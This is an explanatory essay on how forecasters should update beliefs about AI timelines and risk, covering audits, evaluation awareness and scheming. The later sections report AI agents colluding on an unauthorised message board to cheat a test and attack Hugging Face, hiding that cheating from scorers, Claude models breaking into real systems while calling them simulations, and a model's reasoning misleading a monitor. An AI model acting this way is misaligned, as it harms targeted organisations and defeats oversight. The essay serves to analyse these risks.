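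Not everyone underestimated AI progress. The leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters as a group also overestimated AI progress in 2025, and advised them not to change their views much as a result.

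A forecast that turns out too low counts against the forecaster's judgement, but it doesn't show that the forecaster *expected* to revise it. Showing that requires a record of how the same people revised their forecasts over time.

### The AI Futures Project

The best such record belongs to the AI Futures Project, a small group that includes Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. That was the *modal* year, meaning the most likely one. Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Newspapers later treated 2027 as the group's prediction and reported that the group had pushed it back.

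The newspapers had compared that old mode with the output of a new model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor, largely because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before that point. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI moved by about two and a half years over the same period, partly for other reasons. Much of the change in the model's output came from rethinking its structure, and a person can rightly change her mind by thinking, as she does when she works through a hard calculation.

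The table keeps to the medians that the two men gave as their own views.

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
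| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | during 2027 | during 2027 |

Only rows with the same milestone are comparable. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. An Automated Coder is good enough that an AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI.

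In April, the AI Futures Project announced its earlier forecast dates with the line "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) bases them mainly on the *time horizon* measured by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kokotajlo had thought the horizon was doubling every 5.5 months and now thought it was doubling every four. He also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him.

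The August revision was smaller. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers. They also began to assume that companies would go as fast as was technically feasible, which their earlier forecasts had left unclear. This change of definition would bring the date forward for anyone who had been allowing for regulation, even without new evidence.

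Lifland's August forecast gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after October 2070. With a spread that wide, a modest change in credence may be enough to move the median by several years.

METR then reported on its 11-week examination of Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had assigned a probability of under 4% to a speedup that large by November. Kokotajlo's median for the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher had been the end of 2028, but the whole group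 now expected one during 2027.

Such a surprise is compatible with the rule, which allows a rare large move to balance many small ones in the other direction, but it counts heavily against the model. Suppose someone was 80% sure that the model was sound, and thought that a factor of 1.7 had a 30% chance if it was not. By Bayes' rule, learning that the factor was 1.7 should lower their confidence in the model to 0.032 / 0.092, or about 35%.

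But nobody has measured the factor precisely. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's estimate of the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible readings. A forecaster who thought 1.7 very unlikely beforehand should suspect that the true figure is lower than the estimate.

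Mowshowitz asks what the forecasters had expected METR to find, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their internal progress. If they had expected roughly what it found, they should have revised their forecasts in August, and waiting would have broken the rule. But they had seen some of the companies' claims and discounted them. In an internal survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their coding speed-up at a factor of four, and Kokotajlo used a factor of two, partly because he thought staff would exaggerate. He may have discounted too much, but that would be a fault in his prior, and a forecaster with a poor prior can still follow the rule.

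The longer record gives the critics slightly more support. Kokotajlo's medians moved earlier four times between 2018 and 2022, from about 2070 to 2027. They moved later four times between February 2025 and January 2026, then earlier three times in 2026. Eleven moves with only two changes of direction could mean that he updates too little each time. However, eleven coin tosses would produce two or fewer changes about 5% of the time, or 14% if the three moves from August 2025 to January 2026 count as one. The milestones also changed, and some of the drift in 2025 is expected because a median moves later as time passes without the milestone being reached.

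Other individual forecasters changed direction at about the same times. Among prominent people who had published at least two dated forecasts by April 2026, most shortened their timelines in 2023 and 2024, and most lengthened them in 2025. All those who revised between January and April 2026 shortened them. These forecasters were reacting to the same news, and often to each other, so their agreement adds little evidence.

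### A test for too much or too little movement

Economists can check a series of credences without judging the evidence behind it. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, define *movement* as the sum of the squared changes in a credence p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

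To see why, take a single change from p to q and subtract the fall in uncertainty from the movement:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (1 − 2p)(q − p)

The forecaster already knows p, and the rule makes the expected value of q − p zero, so the right-hand side averages zero. In the example of the doctor's test for infection, her credence moves from 40% to either 64% or 16%, so the movement is 0.24², or 0.0576, in both cases. Her uncertainty starts at 0.24 and is equally likely to end at 0.2304 or 0.1344, so it falls by an average of 0.0576, the same as the movement.

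Someone whose credence moves back and forth without getting closer to certainty has therefore updated too much. In an earlier version of the work, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) applied the test to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than three thousand people, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified.

The test needs a lot of data. Augenblick and Rabin recommend the standard version only where total movement is at least 3. A five-point change in credence adds 0.0025 to that total, so reaching 3 would take 1,200 such changes. A question that starts at 50% and reaches a clear answer adds 0.25 on average, so a dozen of those would be enough. But the AI questions with clear answers so far mostly concern benchmarks and revenue, and the arrival of AGI will provide only one answer for each definition of AGI.

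The test also can't be applied to a list of dates alone. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any sequence of expected values, some process would make that sequence very likely. A mean date that swings by decades may be reasonable for a forecaster who thinks AGI could take two years or two centuries, so a critic would also need to know how uncertain the forecaster was at each point. That uncertainty should shrink on average, but it need not shrink with every update. The AI Futures Project told a reader who asked about this that its uncertainty could easily grow over the next year, particularly if AGI came to look further off.

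The test is also poorly suited to this charge. At a credence of 50% the factor 1 − 2p is zero, so a forecaster who always moved from 50% to 75% would pass, despite clearly breaking the rule. A critic could better detect a steady drift by averaging the raw changes in credence across many separate questions.

Those questions have to be independent of one another. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report forecast when AGI would arrive by estimating growth in computing power and in how efficiently developers use it. Her forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks about twenty years too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to her assumption that better algorithms would raise efficiency by about 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. A forecaster who used her figure to date a hundred milestones would have dated nearly all of them too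 late because of that one mistake.

Counting misses that share a cause as if they were independent badly exaggerates the evidence of an error. If ten forecasts were independent and each was equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that all ten would be too low would be one in 1,024. If all ten would be too low if a single trend continued, and that trend had a 30% chance of continuing, the chance would be about 30%.

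### Learning an unknown trend

The main defence of the forecasters is that they were learning how fast AI was improving. The economists Leland Farmer, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson make the general argument in *Learning About the Long Run*, a paper about professional forecasts of interest rates and economic growth. Bayesians who don't know a long-run trend can make a string of errors that look predictable afterwards, even though nobody could have predicted them at the time.

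Suppose scores on some benchmark rise by an average of either 10 or 20 points a quarter, and a forecaster gives each trend a 50% chance. She predicts a rise of 15. If the faster trend is real, and each quarter's noisy result is twice as likely under that trend as under the slower one, her credence in it goes from 50% to 67%, 80% and 89%. Her forecasts go from 15 to 16.7, 18 and 18.9. They are all below the true average of 20, and she revises them upwards each time. But she could not have known to forecast 20 sooner, because if the slower trend had been real, her forecasts would have been too high and she would have revised them downwards.

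Todd describes almost exactly this. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the earlier trend and the faster one. The faster trend held, and his forecasts were repeatedly too low. He had adjusted by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts were more accurate after that. The errors in the example also shrink, from 5 points to 1.1. A forecaster whose errors stay as large every year can't use this defence, unless the trend itself keeps changing.

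The defence doesn't cover all of Todd's errors. He also admits he hadn't appreciated that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He could have corrected this mistake before any of the results came in.

There is also experimental evidence that people update too little on big news. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave participants a 50% prior and signals of many different strengths. Participants moved too little when a signal should have taken them to 67% or higher, and too far when it should have taken them to less than 60%. They also gave too little weight to the number of signals. A forecaster with these habits would overreact to each minor model release but underreact to a year of releases that all pointed the same way, and would then have to keep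 revising in that direction. The published timelines are too few and too inconsistent to show whether AI forecasters have done this.

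## What do new models, incidents and quiet periods show about AI risk?

Surprisingly fast progress is a good reason to expect powerful AI sooner. Whether it is also a reason to be more afraid depends on what a person already thought powerful AI would do. In his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Joe Carlsmith wrote that after releases such as GPT-4, people who hadn't been worried about AI tried the new model, found it impressive, and became much more worried about a catastrophe from *misalignment*, an AI system's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. This makes sense for anyone the model surprised. But Carlsmith had expected AI to improve quickly, and he still instinctively felt more worried. He argued that people who expect to find future AI frightening should already be worried about it.

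### Worrying in advance

Carlsmith's main example concerns GPT-6, which did not exist at the time. Suppose someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their credence in catastrophe should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. Seeing GPT-6 has an 80% chance of raising this figure by 8 points and a 20% chance of lowering it by 32, so the expected change is zero.

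Carlsmith worried that people get this sum wrong because they can't feel afraid of something so distant. They might think GPT-6 has an 80% chance of being scary smart, and put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which gives 18% overall. Then, when they see that GPT-6 is scary smart, they jump to 50%. In principle, a bookmaker could exploit them by getting them to agree now to sell him a ticket for $30 if GPT-6 turns out scary smart. The ticket pays $100 in a catastrophe, so they expect it to be worth $20 in that case, but when the time comes they will value it at $50.

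Carlsmith thought he had made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that anyone would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Together, these figures imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI were built. When he imagined facing machines that outstripped humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more frightened than that. If he expected to put the chance of catastrophe at 20% at that point, for example, his original estimate should have been at least 13%. Soon after publishing the 5% estimate, he raised it to more than 10%.

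OpenAI has since released GPT-6. Someone who held the credences in the example and finds the model scary smart should now be at 50%. To go much higher, they would need other evidence, such as worse behaviour than they expected, because the 50% already accounts for the model's intelligence.

Worry can still rise predictably without any mistake. Carlsmith gives an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which someone travelling down a river is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so she puts her chance of dying at 8%. She will probably see no sign, and her estimate will then rise to 10%, although she still expects to survive. The missing sign alone can't justify a higher estimate than that. If her estimate jumps to 50% after the first mile, either she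 has seen something else or her earlier estimate was wrong. Likewise, someone who thought powerful AI was likely but would probably be safe should become slightly more worried as it approaches.

A person shouldn't always defer to the fears she expects to have later. Someone with a flying phobia knows that she will overestimate the chance of a crash once she is on the plane, but that is no reason to raise her estimate at home. Carlsmith generally trusts his later judgment about AI because he will have seen more by then. He adds that if he meets an advanced AI and finds it less alarming than he expected, he should take that reaction as seriously as he would take fear.

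Carlsmith also warns against defending an old number for the sake of consistency. Someone who put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% last year and puts it at 10% now has made a change that should have had at most a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening. The evidence may have been that surprising, or the old estimate may have been far too low. In the second case, he says, it is better to say "oops" than to lower the new estimate.

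### Alarm inside the companies

Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources for the November Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). She reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed anyone could safely release the companies' most powerful internal models. Recent breakthroughs had "shocked researchers", she wrote, even though AI leaders had long forecast systems that would far surpass human intellect.

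Some of this fear was foreseeable. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, which anyone could have worked out long before such models existed. An employee who had expected these abilities by now learns little from seeing them. They are news to an employee who hadn't, mainly because they leave less time to prepare.

The sources also said that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it. Outsiders should discount the report somewhat, since they can't see the tests and frightened employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a journalist. But the reports about control should still raise their estimate of the danger more than the reports of shock, because an employee might reasonably have expected very capable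 models while also expecting the companies to have learned to control them.

### What a clean test is worth

Companies audit their models for misalignment before releasing them. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, and her audit flags 60% of misaligned models and 5% of others. The chance that the model is misaligned and passes is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%, and the chance that it is aligned and passes is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%. A clean result therefore lowers her estimate of the chance of misalignment to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.76), or about 9.5%. A flag would raise it to 75%.

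The audit is much less informative if misaligned models can recognise it and behave well until it is over. The ability to recognise tests is called *evaluation awareness*. If it cuts the detection rate from 60% to 10%, a clean result lowers the auditor's credence that the model is misaligned only to 0.18 / 0.94, or about 19%. If she thinks the two detection rates are equally likely, she should use their average, 35%, and a clean result lowers her credence to about 15%. A clean result would make her more worried only if misaligned models passed more often than aligned ones.

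Companies publish their test results in documents called system cards. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reports more signs that the model knew when it was being tested. A model may also know this without showing it. Anthropic, citing its system card for Claude Mythos 5, notes that models do not always write down everything they are thinking.

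Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. After several Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests, Anthropic recreated part of the situation in a simulation. Two newer models took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs of one exercise, compared with roughly 80% for Claude Mythos 5. In the recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. A model that attacks a target it believes is simulated might not attack a real one. In the auditor's case, if safe models misbehaved in tests because they recognized them as simulations, and this raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 30%, a flag would raise her credence to about 33% instead of 75%.

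### The charge that nothing counts against catastrophe

Some critics think people who predict catastrophe reason like the judges at Gaia's witch trial. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI trained by present methods would acquire alien preferences and eventually kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the theory makes no testable predictions about earlier systems. They point out that Yudkowsky and Soares count blackmail and cheating by current models as evidence for the theory, but dismiss friendly behaviour because companies train models to be friendly. By that reasoning, the critics say, a colleague who brings in homemade cookies could be planning to poison the office.

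Conservation of expected evidence allows Yudkowsky and Soares to treat unfriendly behaviour as stronger evidence than friendly behaviour, within limits. Suppose a model with alien preferences would be friendly in 95% of conversations and a safe model in 99%. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has alien preferences should raise that to 83% after an unfriendly conversation but lower it only to 49% after a friendly one. Friendliness is weak evidence of safety here because it is likely under both hypotheses. It still counts for something, and Yudkowsky and Soares say only that it is not *much* evidence. Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone in 2018 who did break the rule, by being willing to accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort".

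On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay replied that dangerous behaviour may not appear until models are very capable. This may be true, but if we should expect the same behaviour from today's models whether or not catastrophe is coming, their bad behaviour can't be evidence for catastrophe any more than their good behaviour can be evidence against it. Other defenders of the pessimistic view have argued that the charge of unfalsifiability applies to both sides. Pessimists made risky predictions compared with people who thought that general AI was impossible or would be a passive tool, but not compared with optimists who also expected capable agents. Where the two sides predict the same events, neither theory is more testable than the other.

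Barnett and colleagues face a similar problem. They describe the bad behaviour in the book as "distinctly human" and treat the good behaviour as a sign that training works, so it isn't clear what they would count against their own view. Another forum commenter observed that a superintelligence with human-like selfishness could also be disastrous. Barnett and colleagues do, however, expect a long intermediate stage in which developers can observe and correct problems, so a dangerous fault that appeared suddenly, or that survived repeated attempts to fix it, would count against them.

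Yudkowsky has also attracted suspicion by saying that learning almost any specific fact would move his opinion in the same direction. The remark, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), is about forecasts of when AGI will arrive, not about how dangerous it will be. These forecasts compare the computing power of AI with that of the brain. He thought that anyone who learned in detail how brains and AI systems use computation would see how different they are and give up on the comparison.

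In 2022 a LessWrong user pointed out that Yudkowsky's remark amounts to telling others to correct a credence that already breaks conservation of expected evidence. A commenter gave the example of a project planner who expects *some* setback. Since any setback would delay the project, the planner should allow for a delay before knowing which setback it will be. This kind of correction is legitimate only if the person has really considered the facts that would point the other way, such as a discovery that brains and AI systems are alike in the ways that matter.

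### Commitments made beforehand

The best defence against the charge is to say in advance what would change one's mind. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, did this in his 2025 post *How will we update about scheming?* Scheming means that an AI secretly works towards its own aims while pretending to cooperate. Greenblatt thinks scheming is much more likely in models that can do a lot of complicated reasoning without writing it down.

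In 2026 he compared his earlier views with what had happened. In late 2024 he had put the chance of scheming at about 4% even for models much more capable than Anthropic's Mythos Preview, if developers trained them in much the same way. Finding no schemers among today's models therefore reassured him only slightly, since he had hardly expected any. He did become somewhat less worried about scheming because models had become much more capable while still reasoning in ordinary text. But companies had released models that obviously cheated, which he had expected them not to do. He concluded that the technical problem looked easier than he had thought and that companies were handling it worse than he had expected.

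He made further forecasts in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. In his experience, models often exaggerated what they had achieved, concealed problems and cheated on very hard tasks. He gave a 70% chance that within a year this behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be a main obstacle to using the models, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. He also thought similar faults would very likely persist in work that even experts find hard to check. If they disappear there too, he will have been too pessimistic.

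### The incidents of 2026

Two sets of incidents in 2026 could serve as *warning shots*, meaning harmful or alarming events short of catastrophe that could change minds about the risk. The larger was the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greenblatt (2026), who investigated it with METR, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board in July to help one another cheat on a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the test was scored. The agents went to great lengths to hide their cheating from the automatic scorer but only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

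Such an event can raise the probability of misalignment while lowering the probability of its most frightening form. The table gives invented figures for three hypotheses about the agents. The last column is based on the assumption that the agents were a quarter as likely to be preoccupied with scoring if they were secretly seeking power as under either of the other hypotheses.

| What the agents are like | Credence before | Chance of such a break-in | Credence after the break-in | Credence after learning the motive |
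|---|---|---|---|---|
| They mostly do what developers want | 50% | 2% | 9% | 11% |
| They seek high scores by improper means | 40% | 20% | 73% | 84% |
| They secretly seek power | 10% | 20% | 18% | 5% |

The total for the two kinds of misalignment rises from 50% to 89%, while secret power-seeking falls from 10% to 5%. The fall is only partly good news, since Redwood Research argues that agents which only want to appear successful could eventually take over too, as they become more capable and learn to manipulate how people judge them.

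People on several sides had predicted something like this. Barnett and colleagues had named *reward hacking*, or getting a high score by cheating, among the most plausible future risks, and Yudkowsky and Soares had cited cheating on coding tasks. METR had examined agents at four companies in February and March. According to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small operations outside their developers' control, but not to protect those operations well against being shut down. The Decoder reports that METR had also documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. The 700 agents involved in July are a lot for a small operation, but anyone who took METR's findings seriously should still have changed their mind less than someone who hadn't.

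The other incidents involved Anthropic's models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published nine days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, describes three cases in which Claude entered real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured. At first Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude kept referring to its surroundings as a simulation.

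By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It found that Mythos 5 mostly carried on when researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. These results favour misalignment over honest confusion. But Anthropic found no concealment, coordination or aims beyond the assigned task, and it had seen milder versions of both faults before. It therefore changed its view of how much harm these faults could do, but not of what kind of faults they were. The four incidents are not independent evidence, because the same outside partner built all the tests.

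Some evidence was reassuring. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The training cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero in a test using fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. The success of the advice training is more likely if good values can spread from one situation to another than if models learn only the cases they train on. Anthropic likewise found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test the models had not trained on. Both findings support Barnett and colleagues, who expect developers to fix faults as they find them. They are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, whose theory also allows training to make models behave well in tests.

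### How much comfort to take from silence

Anyone who became more worried because of the July incidents should have become a little less worried in each earlier month when nothing similar came to light. Likewise, people who took comfort from those quiet months can't dismiss the incidents as irrelevant. Barnett and colleagues had cited the fact that people rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone. The incidents don't contradict this, but they weaken any broader argument from AI's good behaviour in everyday use.

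How much a quiet period should reassure people depends on how likely outsiders were to hear of an incident. Anthropic's fourth case happened in January, but the company did not discover it until August. Suppose someone thought it 50% likely that models were prone to such incidents, and that prone models had a 60% chance of causing one within six months. If every incident became public, six quiet months would lower the 50% to about 29%. If only a quarter became public, six quiet months would lower it only to 46%.

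Finding nothing is stronger evidence when the search was thorough. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the January case. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million, found the four known incidents again, and found no others as severe. Finding all four again suggests that the scan could detect incidents of this kind. But the scan relied on Claude to review the transcripts that an initial filter selected. One of the monitors that Anthropic tested separately had missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake.
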